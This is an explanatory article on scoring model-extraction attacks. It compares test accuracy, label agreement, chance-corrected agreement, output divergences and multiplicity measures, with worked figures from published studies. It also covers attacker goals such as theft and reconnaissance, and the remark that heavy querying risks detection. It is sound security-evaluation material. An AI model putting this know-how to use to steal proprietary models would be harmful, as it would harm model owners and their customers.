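# How the success of model extraction is measured

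## What has to be decided before a copied model can be scored?

Model extraction, or model stealing, means building a copy of a machine learning model when you can only send it inputs and read its outputs. The usual setting is a paid prediction service, where a company keeps its trained model on its own servers and charges customers for answers. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, showed that a customer can use these answers to build a copy. Their copies of models hosted by Amazon and BigML gave the same answers as the originals on 100% of the inputs tested.

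That figure depends on the researchers' choices as well as on the copy. They picked the inputs, compared predicted classes rather than the probabilities behind them, and reported the share of matches rather than the largest error.

The model being copied is the target model (in some papers, the victim or oracle), written $f$. The copy is the substitute model (in some papers, the surrogate, clone or knockoff), written $g$.

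### From answers to a copy

Most research on scoring copies concerns classifiers, models that assign an input to one of $K$ classes. A neural network classifier first computes one raw number per class, called a logit. A function called softmax then turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Logits of 2, 1 and 0, for example, become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The label is the class with the highest probability, which here is the first. Each step loses information, because adding 5 to all three logits leaves the probabilities unchanged, and many different sets of probabilities give the same label.

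A query is one input sent to the target, together with the answer that comes back. Services differ in how much they return. In *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019) distinguish five levels: the label alone, the label with its probability, the few most likely classes with their probabilities, the probabilities of all classes, and the logits. Access to the logits is mostly limited to laboratory experiments. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) knew of no production model that returned its complete logits. The level affects scoring as well as copying, because a scorer who sees only labels cannot compare probabilities.

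The standard way to make a substitute is to train it on the target's answers. The copier collects inputs, sends each one to the target and stores the reply. The copier then adjusts the substitute's weights, the numbers that determine what a network computes, until its outputs resemble the stored replies. The usual yardstick during training is the cross-entropy loss, averaged over the queried inputs:

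$$-\sum_{k} f(x)_k \log g(x)_k$$

The loss is small when $g$ puts high probability on the classes where $f$ does. If the target returns only a label, the copier uses a probability of 1 for that class and 0 for the rest. Other attacks skip training and calculate the target's weights from carefully chosen queries.

In one experiment by Jagielski and colleagues, the target model classified the small photographs of CIFAR-10, a standard collection with ten classes, and was right on 95.75% of the test images. The copier had the 50,000 training images without their labels, queried the target on 4,000 of them, and used the rest as unlabelled training data. The copy gave the true label on 93.29% of test images and the target's label on 93.99%, so its score depends on which labels it is compared with.

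### Three things a copier may want

Jagielski and colleagues sorted extraction attacks by their goal, and later papers have largely kept the scheme. The easiest goal is task accuracy: the substitute should give the true label $y$ as often as possible on inputs from the task, whatever the target outputs. It need not repeat the target's mistakes and may be more accurate.

Fidelity is the copy's agreement with the target, whether or not the target is right. In the formal definition, the copier first chooses a distribution of inputs and a similarity function, which is a rule for when two outputs count as alike. The copier then tries to make $g(x)$ and $f(x)$ alike with the highest possible probability for inputs from that distribution. Jagielski and colleagues used only one similarity function, which checks whether the labels match.

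Functional equivalence is stricter and requires $g(x) = f(x)$ for every possible input. A substitute that achieves it has perfect fidelity on every distribution and under every similarity function. Identical weights would be a stricter goal still, but Jagielski and colleagues call it a "strawman". In the common type of network they study, doubling a neuron's incoming weights and its bias (a constant that the neuron adds) while halving its outgoing weights leaves every output unchanged, so no query can distinguish the two versions.

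A drawing in the same paper shows how the goals differ, and *In Model Extraction, Don't Just Ask 'How?'* (Jagielski and Papernot, 2020) explains it in detail. Red crosses and blue dots are scattered on a plane, and a classifier is a line that should separate them. The blue line is the target, and it has two crosses and two dots on the wrong side. A green line takes a slightly different course but leaves every point on the same side as the blue line does, so it repeats all four mistakes. An orange line separates the crosses from the dots perfectly.

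If the drawing held twenty points, the target would have a test accuracy of 80%. The green copy would also have an accuracy of 80%, and would agree with the target on every point. The orange copy would have an accuracy of 100%, but would agree with the target on only 80% of the points. Which copy is better depends on its purpose. According to Jagielski and Papernot, a thief who wants to stop paying for the service would prefer the orange copy. Someone on reconnaissance, who studies the copy to attack the original later, would prefer the green one.

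Even the green line is not functionally equivalent to the blue one. The two lines give opposite answers in the strips of the plane between them, and the agreement score is perfect only because no point happens to fall there. *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (2026) examines whether stolen models with high fidelity really behave like their targets.

The difference between agreement on a chosen distribution and equivalence on all inputs is easy to miss because both are called "fidelity". Jagielski and colleagues use the word for the first, and Carlini and colleagues use it for the second. Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2023), in *I Know What You Trained Last Summer*, found "extraction accuracy", "similarity" and "agreement" in use for the same quantity. "Extraction accuracy" is especially confusing because the quantity involves no true labels. A plainer name is "label agreement",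 the share of evaluation inputs on which target and substitute give the same label.

None of the three goals has a fixed score that counts as success. Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Labeling Oracles*, write that they know of no extraction literature that formally defines success. For a thief, they suggest an economic test, which is that copying a model should cost less than building one. They estimate that labelling all 60,000 CIFAR-10 images costs roughly $2,000 to $2,400. An attack that needs 20 million artificial queries therefore breaks even only if a query costs less than $0.00012, while an attack that needs 3,000 queries breaks even at 80 cents per query. At the lowest price Google allowed in 2016, $0.50 per 1,000 queries, the 20 million would have cost $10,000. So of two substitutes with the same test accuracy, one may have been worth making and the other not.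 For this reason, papers usually report scores alongside the query budget, the largest number of inputs the copier may send, which measures the cost of the copy but not how good it is.

### What, where and how

Most scores that compare a substitute with its target have the same general form:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\left[\,d\big(f(x),\, g(x)\big)\,\right]$$

The score is the average distance $d$ between the two models' answers to inputs $x$ drawn according to a rule $D$. In practice, the scorer averages over a finite set of inputs. Tramèr and colleagues used this form in 2016, once with the test set and once with inputs spread evenly over the whole input space.

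The distance $d$ determines whether the scorer compares labels or probabilities. For labels, Tramèr and colleagues use a distance of 0 if they match and 1 if they differ, so the average is the share of inputs on which the models disagree, or one minus label agreement. *DivQAT* (2025) reports this share as "disagreement" and likens it to an ordinary error rate with the target's predictions in place of the true labels. For probabilities, Tramèr and colleagues use the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities. If the target answers (0.51, 0.49) and the substitute answers (0.49, 0.51), the labels differ, so the label distance is 1, its maximum, but the total variation distance is only 0.02.

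The formula also assumes that $f(x)$ is a single fixed answer, but some targets answer partly at random. *Are Spiking Neural Networks Harder to Steal?* (2026) studies networks that compute with discrete pulses and can label the same image differently from one query to the next. If a target calls an image a cat in 70% of queries and a dog in the other 30%, a copy does best by always answering "cat", which matches the target 70% of the time. The paper therefore sends each evaluation input to the target 25 times to estimate how often the most frequent label comes up. That frequency, averaged over the inputs, is the highest expected agreement for any copy. A score of 85% is close to the best possible if this maximum is 87%, but leaves more room for improvement if it is 100%.

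The evaluation distribution $D$ determines which inputs are used to compare the copy with the target. The natural choice is held-out data of the same kind as the target's training data, but it does not suit every purpose. A copier may want to use the copy to make adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly so that a model changes its answer. Jagielski and colleagues point out that such a copier should care about agreement on altered inputs. Ordinary test data can also leave parts of a model untested. *SoK* (2026), a review of privacy attacks that exploit explanations of a model's answers, gives the example of a decision tree, which sorts inputs through a branching series of questions. A copy can agree closely with the tree on natural test data and still lack branches that no test input reached.

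The last choice is how to combine the results for single inputs. An average forgives rare failures: a substitute that goes badly wrong on one input in 10,000 still has 99.99% agreement. The alternative is to ask about the worst case. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, offer a definition that covers the ground between the two. They call $f$ and $g$ $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-functionally equivalent on a set $S$ if

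$$\Pr_{x \in S}\big[\,|f(x) - g(x)| \le \varepsilon\,\big] \ge 1 - \delta$$

The outputs may differ by more than $\varepsilon$ on at most a fraction $\delta$ of the inputs. Setting $\delta = 0$ allows no exceptions, which makes this a worst-case requirement.

For $\delta = 10^{-9}$, they drew a billion inputs and took the largest difference they saw. For $\delta = 0$, the limit must hold for every input, which no amount of sampling can establish. Finding the largest difference over all inputs is NP-hard, meaning that no known method does it efficiently in general, even with both sets of weights, so they calculated upper bounds instead. For one network with 1,110 parameters, the largest difference among the billion inputs was about $3 \times 10^{-10}$, and the bound for all inputs was about $9 \times 10^{-8}$, some 300 times larger. The copy is excellent by either number, but the ratio gives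 an idea of how far the true maximum could exceed the largest difference found in even a billion samples.

### Five measures and who can compute them

Test accuracy, the score papers report most often, does not fit the general form because it compares $g(x)$ with the true label $y$ and does not involve $f$. Any good model for the task can score well, even if its maker never queried the target. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues, 2025) therefore argues that test accuracy is meaningful only alongside the target's own accuracy. Even then, two models with equal accuracy may err on different inputs, though their accuracies limit how often their labels can differ. Parameter distance does not fit the form either, because it compares weights directly and needs no inputs.

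*Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) classifies ways of comparing networks' outputs partly by whether the scorer needs to see inside the models and whether they need true labels. The five measures common in extraction research differ in much the same ways.

| Measure | What the scorer compares | What the scorer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Test accuracy | The substitute's label with the true label | Test inputs with true labels; no access to the target |
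| Label agreement | The substitute's label with the target's label | Any inputs, and the target's label for each |
| Output divergence | The two models' probabilities | Any inputs, and the target's probabilities for each |
| Transfer rate | Whether adversarial examples made on the substitute also change the target's answer | Usually the substitute's weights, and the target's labels for the altered inputs; true labels in some versions |
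| Parameter distance | The two models' weights, after allowing for rewritings that leave the function unchanged | The weights of both models |

In most experiments the researcher both controls the target and attacks it. Tramèr and colleagues, for instance, trained the targets in their own Amazon and BigML accounts and then attacked them. Such a researcher has the target's weights or can retrain it, has a labelled test set, and can query the target without limit, and so can use every row of the table.

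Someone who attacks a commercial service may have no labelled data for its task. Oliynyk and colleagues list the substitute's test accuracy among the things that may then be impossible to measure. The attacker can still measure label agreement, because the target supplies the labels, but each evaluation input requires another query. Checking 10,000 inputs would have cost only $5 at Google's 2016 minimum price, but heavy querying also makes it more likely that the provider will notice. Oliynyk and colleagues recommend counting any validation set labelled by the target as part of the query budget.

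A real copier cannot compute parameter distance, because doing so requires the weights that the copier is trying to find. In 2024, for example, Carlini and colleagues recovered the whole final layer of two OpenAI language models, ada and babbage, for under $20 in queries. They then asked OpenAI, which had the real weights, to confirm that the method had worked.

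## How do test accuracy and label agreement differ, and what do they hide?

Test accuracy and label agreement differ only in the labels that the substitute has to match, the true ones or the target's. On $n$ evaluation inputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$ with true labels $y_1, \dots, y_n$, the formulas are

$$\text{test accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}[g(x_i) = y_i] \qquad\qquad \text{label agreement} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}[g(x_i) = f(x_i)]$$

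Here $f(x_i)$ and $g(x_i)$ are the two models' labels, and $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise.

Test accuracy and label agreement are often almost equal. In *Careful What You Wish For*, Khaled, Nicolescu and Gohring de Magalhães (2022) copied a classifier for SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. With budgets of 15,000, 25,000 and 50,000 queries, their copies had test accuracies of 57.17%, 71.65% and 84.29%, and agreed with the target on 57.50%, 72.01% and 84.84% of the test images.

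The reason becomes clear if we sort the evaluation inputs by what the two models do with them:

| Target | Substitute | Share of inputs | Adds to the substitute's accuracy | Adds to agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | $r$ | Yes | Yes |
| Right | Wrong | $l$ | No | No |
| Wrong | Right | $c$ | Yes | No |
| Wrong | Same wrong label | $s$ | No | Yes |
| Wrong | Different wrong label | $d$ | No | No |

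The substitute's accuracy is $r + c$ and its agreement with the target is $r + s$, where $r$ is the share of inputs that both models label correctly, $c$ is the share on which the substitute corrects the target's error, and $s$ is the share on which it repeats that error. Agreement therefore exceeds accuracy by $s - c$. Because $s$ and $c$ are both parts of the target's error rate, the two scores can never differ by more than that rate. The target of Khaled and colleagues was wrong on only 3.86% of the test images, so the scores could differ by at most 3.86 percentage points.

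Accuracy and agreement can differ more when the target is less accurate. In *HODA*, Sadeghzadeh, Sobhanian and colleagues (2022) attacked one classifier for CIFAR-10 and another for CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. The CIFAR-10 target was right on 94.36% of test images, and its best copy had 79.86% accuracy and 81.36% agreement. The CIFAR-100 target was right on only 76.38%, and its best copy had 60.36% accuracy and 64.90% agreement. The two scores can also rank attacks differently. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (2026), which tests language models and measures fidelity as similarity between texts, reports near-best accuracy for the attack with the lowest fidelity.

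### The range that two accuracies leave open

The target's test accuracy, $a$, and the substitute's, $b$, limit the agreement $A$ even before anyone compares the models' labels.

For the upper limit, note that the models disagree wherever exactly one of them is right, which happens on a share $l + c$ of the inputs. Since $a = r + l$ and $b = r + c$, the accuracies differ by $|l - c|$, and $l + c$ cannot be smaller than that. For the lower limit, suppose that the two models never err on the same input. Their errors then take up $(1 - a) + (1 - b)$ of the inputs, and both models are right on the rest. Any overlap between the errors only enlarges the rest. Together,

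$$\max(0,\; a + b - 1) \;\le\; A \;\le\; 1 - |a - b|$$

*The Illusion of Equivalency* (2026), a study of compressed language models, proves the same lower limit for the share of inputs that both models get right.

*SoK* warns that high test accuracy can coexist with low agreement, and these limits show how low agreement can be. Two models that are each right 95% of the time must agree on at least 90% of inputs, but if each is right only 60% of the time, they could agree on anything from 20% to 100%. For the CIFAR-100 copy above, agreement could have been anywhere between 36.7% and 84.0%, so the measured 64.90% added information that accuracy alone did not provide.

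The CIFAR-10 copy that Jagielski and colleagues made with 4,000 queries, using a training method called MixMatch, is closer to the first case. The target's accuracy was 95.75% and the copy's was 93.29%, so their agreement had to be between 89.0% and 97.5%, and it was measured at 93.99%.

Even all three figures together do not determine how faithfully the copy follows the target's errors. The test set holds 10,000 images, so the target made 425 errors and the copy 671. The counts below are approximate, because the published scores are medians over late stages of training. Both columns fit them exactly:

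| Outcome | If the copy repeats as many errors as possible | If it repeats as few as possible |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 9,152 | 9,329 |
| Only the target right | 423 | 246 |
| Only the copy right | 177 | 0 |
| Same wrong label | 247 | 70 |
| Different wrong labels | 1 | 355 |

The copy may repeat 58% of the target's errors or only 16%. The difference hardly matters for theft but matters a great deal for reconnaissance. Publishing the number of shared errors would have settled the question.

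### How much agreement to expect by chance

Two accurate models agree often simply because both are usually right. To find out how much of an agreement score this explains, imagine two models with accuracies $a$ and $b$ that make their errors independently. Both are right with probability $ab$. Both are wrong with probability $(1-a)(1-b)$, and if their errors spread evenly over the $K - 1$ wrong classes, they pick the same wrong class in one of $K - 1$ such cases. The expected agreement is

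$$e = ab + \frac{(1-a)(1-b)}{K-1}$$

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) uses a similar expression to compare language models on multiple-choice questions. For the MixMatch copy, $e$ is about 89.4%. The measured 93.99% is only 4.6 points higher, out of the 10.6 points that separate 89.4% from perfect agreement. A corrected score expresses this as a fraction:

$$\frac{A - e}{1 - e} = \frac{0.9399 - 0.8936}{1 - 0.8936} \approx 0.44$$

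A score of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more than chance, and a negative score means less than chance.

This fraction has the form of Cohen's kappa, a statistic from 1960 that psychologists and physicians use to compare two people's judgements. Versions of kappa differ in how they define chance agreement. The usual version multiplies the frequencies with which the two models give each label, then adds up the products. With ten equally common classes, chance agreement is about 10%, and the MixMatch copy gets a kappa of 0.93. That only shows that the copy does much better than random guessing, which was already clear from its test accuracy.

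*Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) introduced another version, error consistency, to test whether people and neural networks fail on the same images. It records only whether each answer is right or wrong, so two wrong answers match even if their labels differ, and chance agreement becomes $ab + (1-a)(1-b)$. The published figures for the MixMatch copy allow different values of error consistency, such as 0.42 in the left column of the last table and 0.76 in the right. The right column scores higher although the copy there repeats far fewer of the target's wrong labels. Error consistency is therefore useful for comparing which inputs are difficult for two models, but it is a poor guide to whether a copy reproduces the target's answers.

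Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, give kappa a concrete meaning. Suppose a second model copies the first model's response with probability $p$, and otherwise draws a response at random with the same frequencies as the first. Kappa then equals $p$, so a value of 0.4 corresponds to copying 40% of the responses and drawing the rest at random.

This reading fails when the two models' accuracies differ, because the difference caps the score. Klein and colleagues prove that if the target makes no errors on the test set, every imperfect copy has an error consistency of 0, however good it is. The cap also affects ordinary copies. The MixMatch copy's agreement could not exceed 97.5%, so its corrected score could not exceed 0.77. Its agreement covered 0.57 of the distance from 89.4% to that 97.5% limit.

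Jagielski and colleagues published six CIFAR-10 results, three with ordinary training on the queried images and three with MixMatch. The first two columns of numbers are theirs, and the rest are calculated from the formulas above.

| Copy | Test accuracy | Agreement | Expected from independent errors | Upper limit | Share of the distance to 100% | Share of the distance to the upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
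| Ordinary, 250 queries | 53.35% | 53.61% | 51.3% | 57.6% | 0.05 | 0.37 |
| Ordinary, 1,000 queries | 73.47% | 73.96% | 70.5% | 77.7% | 0.12 | 0.48 |
| Ordinary, 4,000 queries | 86.51% | 87.37% | 82.9% | 90.8% | 0.26 | 0.57 |
| MixMatch, 250 queries | 87.98% | 88.79% | 84.3% | 92.2% | 0.29 | 0.57 |
| MixMatch, 1,000 queries | 90.63% | 91.39% | 86.8% | 94.9% | 0.35 | 0.57 |
| MixMatch, 4,000 queries | 93.29% | 93.99% | 89.4% | 97.5% | 0.44 | 0.57 |

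Over the last four rows, agreement rises by 6.6 points while the final column stays the same. These copies agree with the target more often because they are right more often, and the figures give no evidence that they follow it more closely where their accuracy leaves room for agreement to vary. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), a comparison of vision models with people, similarly says that uncorrected overlap in errors "mostly restates accuracy".

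A corrected score above 0 is still weak evidence of copying, because models trained separately for the same task do not err independently. Some images are blurred, ambiguous or wrongly labelled, and most models fail on them. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) compares 66 classifiers for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, with an average accuracy of 75.6%. If two such models erred independently, both would be right or both wrong on about 63% of images. According to *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?* (2020), the measured shares were about 25 percentage points higher than expected under independence. For two average models, that gives an error consistency of roughly 0.68, although none of these classifiers was an extracted copy.

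A better comparison is a model trained for the same task without querying the target. Jagielski and colleagues made this comparison in their largest experiment, where the target had been trained on a billion Instagram photographs. They measured a looser form of agreement, based on the five most likely classes. A network trained on the ordinary ImageNet labels agreed with the target on 93.93% of images, and the same kind of network trained on the target's answers agreed on 94.64%. Using the target's answers added about 0.7 points, but a reader who saw only the second figure might credit all of it to the attack.

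### When one class dominates

Agreement is also easy to obtain when most inputs belong to one class. *DualCF* (Wang, Qian and Miao, 2022) used 150,000 credit records, of which 139,974 are labelled "good" and 10,026 "bad". A program that answers "good" for every applicant would have a test accuracy of 93.3%. If the target labels the same proportion of applicants "good", the program also agrees with it 93.3% of the time, without having sent it any queries. That is close to the MixMatch copy's score, though the program would be useless for telling good applicants from bad ones.

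Cohen's kappa for the constant program is 0, because chance agreement for these label frequencies is also 93.3%. *ragR* (2026), a software package for evaluating language-model systems, reports kappa beside an alternative called Gwet's AC1, whose estimate of chance agreement shrinks as one class becomes dominant. AC1 therefore stays close to raw agreement, and it would give the constant program about 0.93. That may suit a comparison of two careful human raters who both see mostly good cases. Kappa is safer for a copied model, because the score needs to show whether the copy identifies the applicants the target rejects.

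Wang and colleagues avoided the problem by keeping all the "bad" records and an equal number of "good" ones, so that a constant answer would score about 50%. However, the score no longer reflects the mix of applicants a bank would see. Suppose a copy agrees with the target on 99% of the applicants whom the target labels "good" and on 80% of those it labels "bad". If the target's labels are split evenly, overall agreement is 89.5%. If they follow the original proportions, it is 97.7%. Reporting agreement separately for each label avoids having to choose between these proportions, and it requires no true labels.

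### Hard inputs and the target's mistakes

An overall score also averages over easy and difficult inputs. To measure difficulty, Sadeghzadeh and colleagues trained each target for 100 epochs, or passes through the training data, and saved a version after every epoch. They defined an input's hardness as the epoch from which its predicted label stays the same until the end of training, so the measure needs no true labels. The label for a clear photograph of a horse might stop changing after three epochs, while the label for an animal half hidden by a fence might still change after ninety.

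One paper on detecting extraction attacks, whose queries tend to be harder than those of ordinary customers, also sorted test images into ten groups by hardness and scored four copies on each group. For every attack, both accuracy and agreement fell as the images became harder. Agreement was also much lower on images the target misclassified than on those it classified correctly.

The MixMatch copy shows the same pattern. It agreed with the target on between 95.6% and 97.4% of the 9,575 images that the target classified correctly, but on between 16% and 58% of the 425 that the target got wrong. An overall agreement of 94% therefore mainly reflects images that the target labels correctly, as any good classifier would.

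Sadeghzadeh and colleagues also found that, in the hardest groups, the copies correctly classified some images that the target got wrong. Such cases became more common as hardness rose. Each one raises the copy's accuracy but lowers its agreement with the target. The researchers suspect that the target's probabilities carry extra information that lets a copy find the right class when the target narrowly misses it. Other explanations are possible, because any two imperfect classifiers will sometimes differ in this way.

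These cases affect the total more when a test set contains more hard images. For one CIFAR-10 classifier in the study, 41% of the test images fell in the easiest group, and the classifier was right on 99.9% of them. The hardest group held 7.4% of the images, and the classifier was right on 55% of those. A copy that agreed with this classifier on half of the hardest images and 99% of the others would still agree with it on 95% of all images. CIFAR-100 has more hard images, so a copy of the same quality would agree on a smaller share of images there.

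Jagielski and colleagues found a similar pattern with a different measure. They ranked test images of clothing by how typical each was of its class, and compared the labels from 90 models they had trained for another experiment. Nearly all the models gave the same label as the target on roughly the most typical half of the images. Agreement on those images therefore does little to distinguish a good copy from a mediocre one, and agreement on the less typical half is more informative.

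### Sampling error

A test set is a sample, and another sample of the same kind would give a slightly different score. For an agreement $A$ on $n$ independently drawn inputs, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{A(1-A)}{n}}$$

If two models agree on 94% of 10,000 test inputs, the standard error of that figure is 0.24 percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 93.5% to 94.5%. A difference of a few tenths of a point between two papers may therefore be only sampling error.

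Scores from small test sets are much less certain. *DualCF* includes a Boston housing dataset of 506 records and sets aside a quarter of them for evaluation. With about 126 test records, an agreement of 94% is uncertain by about 4 points either way, and a single record changes the score by 0.8 points. Measuring agreement on only part of a large test set also increases the uncertainty. On the 425 images that the MixMatch target misclassified, a measured agreement of 50% would be uncertain by almost 5 points either way.

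Chance correction magnifies the error because it divides by a small number. An uncertainty of half a percentage point in the MixMatch copy's agreement becomes about 0.04 in its corrected score of 0.44. Klein and colleagues calculated intervals for error consistency by bootstrapping. They drew many random samples from the test set, each as large as the set itself and with repeats allowed, and recalculated the score for each sample. The interval contains the middle 95% of these scores. In simulations with a true error consistency of 0.5, the interval was still about 0.2 wide with 400 inputs. For models that were nearly always right, small samples also gave estimates that were too low on average.

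When two copies are tested on the same images, their separate confidence intervals exaggerate the uncertainty about which is better. Only images on which exactly one copy matches the target affect the difference between their agreement rates. A bootstrap that resamples the images and scores both copies on each resample accounts for this.

None of these intervals accounts for variation between runs of the attack. A copier who starts again with different queries and different random initial weights gets a different substitute. Wang and colleagues therefore ran every attack 100 times for each number of queries and reported the average agreement and its standard deviation. They treat a small deviation as an advantage in itself, which is reasonable because a real copier may get only one attempt.

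### Same agreement, different decisions

Two copies can agree with the target equally often and still differ from each other. If each agrees with the target on 96% of inputs, they can disagree with each other on up to 8%, because they may depart from the target on different inputs. Baltz, Hara and Aïvodji argue in *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (June 2026) that the target's answers to a limited set of queries do not determine a unique copy, because many substitutes fit those answers about equally well.

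Statisticians call a collection of models with nearly equal performance a Rashomon set. Listing every such model is impossible for a neural network, so Baltz and colleagues sampled some with dropout, which randomly switches off a small part of a network. They trained one target per dataset and extracted a copy of it with each of two attacks. They then applied dropout to each finished copy many times, and each random pattern gave a slightly different model. They used ten dropout rates from 1% to 10% and sampled 5,000 models at each rate, or 500 for the text classifier, which required more computation.

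Two of their measures compare the sampled models $h$ in a set $S$ with a reference model $h_0$, around which the set is built:

$$\text{ambiguity} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{h \in S} \mathbb{1}[h(x_i) \ne h_0(x_i)] \qquad\qquad \text{discrepancy} = \max_{h \in S} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}[h(x_i) \ne h_0(x_i)]$$

Ambiguity is the share of inputs that at least one sampled model labels differently from the reference. Discrepancy is the largest share that any one sampled model labels differently. The formulas differ only in whether they take the maximum over models or the average over inputs first, but the results can be very different.

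The clearest example is PneumoniaMNIST, a set of chest X-rays with two classes. Agreement with the target stayed near 96% at all dropout rates for both attacks, while ambiguity rose from 0.30 to 0.72 with one attack and from 0.33 to 0.74 with the other. Discrepancy stayed below 0.044. The text classifier, which sorted financial news by sentiment, showed a similar contrast. Its agreement was between 92% and 95%, while ambiguity grew from about 0.14 at the lowest dropout rate to as much as 0.87 at higher ones.

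Baltz and colleagues conclude that a copy with high agreement is not a substitute for the target, because many people could receive a different decision depending on which copy the thief obtained. The general conclusion is sound, and the 8% calculation above already implies a version of it, but the ambiguity figures make the problem look larger than it is.

An input counts as ambiguous if at least one of the 5,000 sampled models changes its label. Suppose each model independently has a one in 10,000 chance of changing a given label. The chance that at least one model changes it is then 5% with 500 models, 39% with 5,000, and 99% with 50,000. Ambiguity therefore depends on how many models the researcher samples, so the values for text, from 500 models, are not comparable with those for images.

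The paper's own results show that ambiguity can be high even when each model differs little from the reference. On ACSMobility, a census dataset about whether people have moved home in the past year, ambiguity reached 1.00 at dropout rates of up to 3%. For every person in the test data, at least one model's label differed from the reference's. Yet discrepancy was close to 0, so no model differed from the reference on more than a tiny share of people. On the X-rays, 17 models that each changed a different 4.35% of the labels would be enough to produce an ambiguity of 0.74. Discrepancy is more relevant to someone who uses a stolen model, because they use only one. The average disagreement over all sampled models would be better still, because discrepancy is a maximum over models and, like ambiguity, tends to grow as more models are sampled.

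The sampled models are perturbed versions of one substitute, whereas a copier who repeated the attack would get a newly trained model. Baltz and colleagues acknowledge that dropout explores only the neighbourhood of one copy, and they regard their results as conservative because the full set of possible copies is larger. That may be right, since Jagielski and colleagues found that retrained copies disagree with one another even on ordinary test data. But a larger set of possible copies does not show how often two real extractions would differ. Measuring that requires repeating the extraction. Applying the same dropout to the target would be a useful control. If the target's labels proved equally ambiguous, the ambiguity would reflect the method and the difficulty of the data rather than extraction.

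The findings on fairness do not have the counting problem, because each value describes one model. On three tasks with US census data, the researchers compared results for people recorded as White and people recorded as Black or African American. They used four measures:

- Statistical parity compares how often the two groups receive the positive label.
- Equal opportunity makes that comparison only among people whose true label is positive.
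- Predictive equality makes it only among people whose true label is negative.
- Equalized odds adds the gaps from equal opportunity and predictive equality.

The gaps varied little on the task about moving home and more on the tasks about income and employment. Statistical parity and equal opportunity shifted noticeably with one of the two attacks. Poorer copies may explain part of this variation, because the results combine all ten dropout rates, and agreement with the target on the income task fell visibly as the dropout rate rose.

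High overall agreement can hide frequent disagreement within a small group. If overall agreement is $A$ and a group makes up a share $w$ of the test data, the two models may disagree on as much as $(1 - A)/w$ of the group. With 96% agreement and a group that makes up a tenth of the data, that is 40% of the group. An evaluator can check for this by calculating agreement within each group, which requires only the two models' labels and a record of group membership.

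## What does comparing output probabilities add to comparing labels?

Label agreement is the same whether the target gives its answer a probability of 51% or 99%. If the target returns probabilities, a scorer can also calculate an output divergence, which is any measure of the difference between two models' probabilities. Oliynyk and colleagues don't include divergence in their list of three common measures of an attack's effectiveness, which are accuracy, label agreement and the transfer of adversarial examples.

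Suppose a target with three classes answers (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) for some input, and three copies answer as follows:

- Copy A: (0.6, 0.3, 0.1)
- Copy B: (0.9, 0.05, 0.05)
- Copy C: (0.44, 0.46, 0.10)

Copy C's probabilities are closer to the target's than copy B's are, even though copy B gives the same label as the target and copy C doesn't. For some purposes, that makes copy C the better copy. For example, if a clinic orders a follow-up test whenever the second class has a probability of at least 0.2, it would order the test using the target or copy C, but not using copy B.

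### Measures of divergence

Write $f_k$ and $g_k$ for the probabilities that the target and the substitute give to class $k$. In symbols, the total variation distance is

$$\mathrm{TV}(f, g) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_k |f_k - g_k|$$

Total variation distance runs from 0 to 1 and equals the largest difference between the probabilities that the two models assign to any group of classes. A shift of 0.05 counts the same whether a probability falls from 0.55 to 0.50 or from 0.05 to 0.

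The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence depends on ratios instead:

$$\mathrm{KL}(f \Vert g) = \sum_k f_k \log \frac{f_k}{g_k}$$

For copy B, the three terms are −0.243, 0.538 and 0.069, which add up to 0.364 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. The second class contributes the largest term because copy B gives it only a sixth of the target's probability. If a copy gives zero probability to a class that has a nonzero probability under the target, the ratio has a zero in its denominator and the KL divergence is infinite. A copy that answered (0.7, 0.3, 0) would have an infinite KL divergence, though its total variation distance from the target is only 0.1.

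Swapping the models gives $\mathrm{KL}(g \Vert f)$, often called reverse KL. The substitute's probabilities now weight the terms, so the result is large when the substitute favours classes that the target all but excludes. The Jensen–Shannon divergence avoids both the asymmetry and the infinities by comparing each model with their average, $m = (f + g)/2$:

$$\mathrm{JS}(f, g) = \frac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(f \Vert m) + \frac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(g \Vert m)$$

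It cannot exceed $\log 2$, or about 0.693 nats, because $m_k$ is always at least half of $f_k$ and half of $g_k$.

Cross-entropy, the usual training loss for substitutes, is the KL divergence plus the target's entropy, which measures how widely the target spreads its probability:

$$-\sum_k f_k \log g_k = H(f) + \mathrm{KL}(f \Vert g), \qquad H(f) = -\sum_k f_k \log f_k$$

The copier cannot change $H(f)$, so minimising cross-entropy also minimises KL. But cross-entropy is hard to interpret as a score. Even the perfect copy A gets 0.898, and the score can rise on unfamiliar data just because the target is less certain there.

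The mean squared logit error compares the logits themselves:

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_k \left(z^f_k - z^g_k\right)^2$$

Before comparing logits, the scorer should shift each set to an average of zero, because models with identical probabilities can have logits that differ by a constant. The error between logits also gives unlikely classes as much weight as likely ones. If the target gives a class a probability of one in a million and the copy gives it one in a billion, their logits for that class can differ by about 6.9, although the difference hardly matters to anyone who uses the probabilities.

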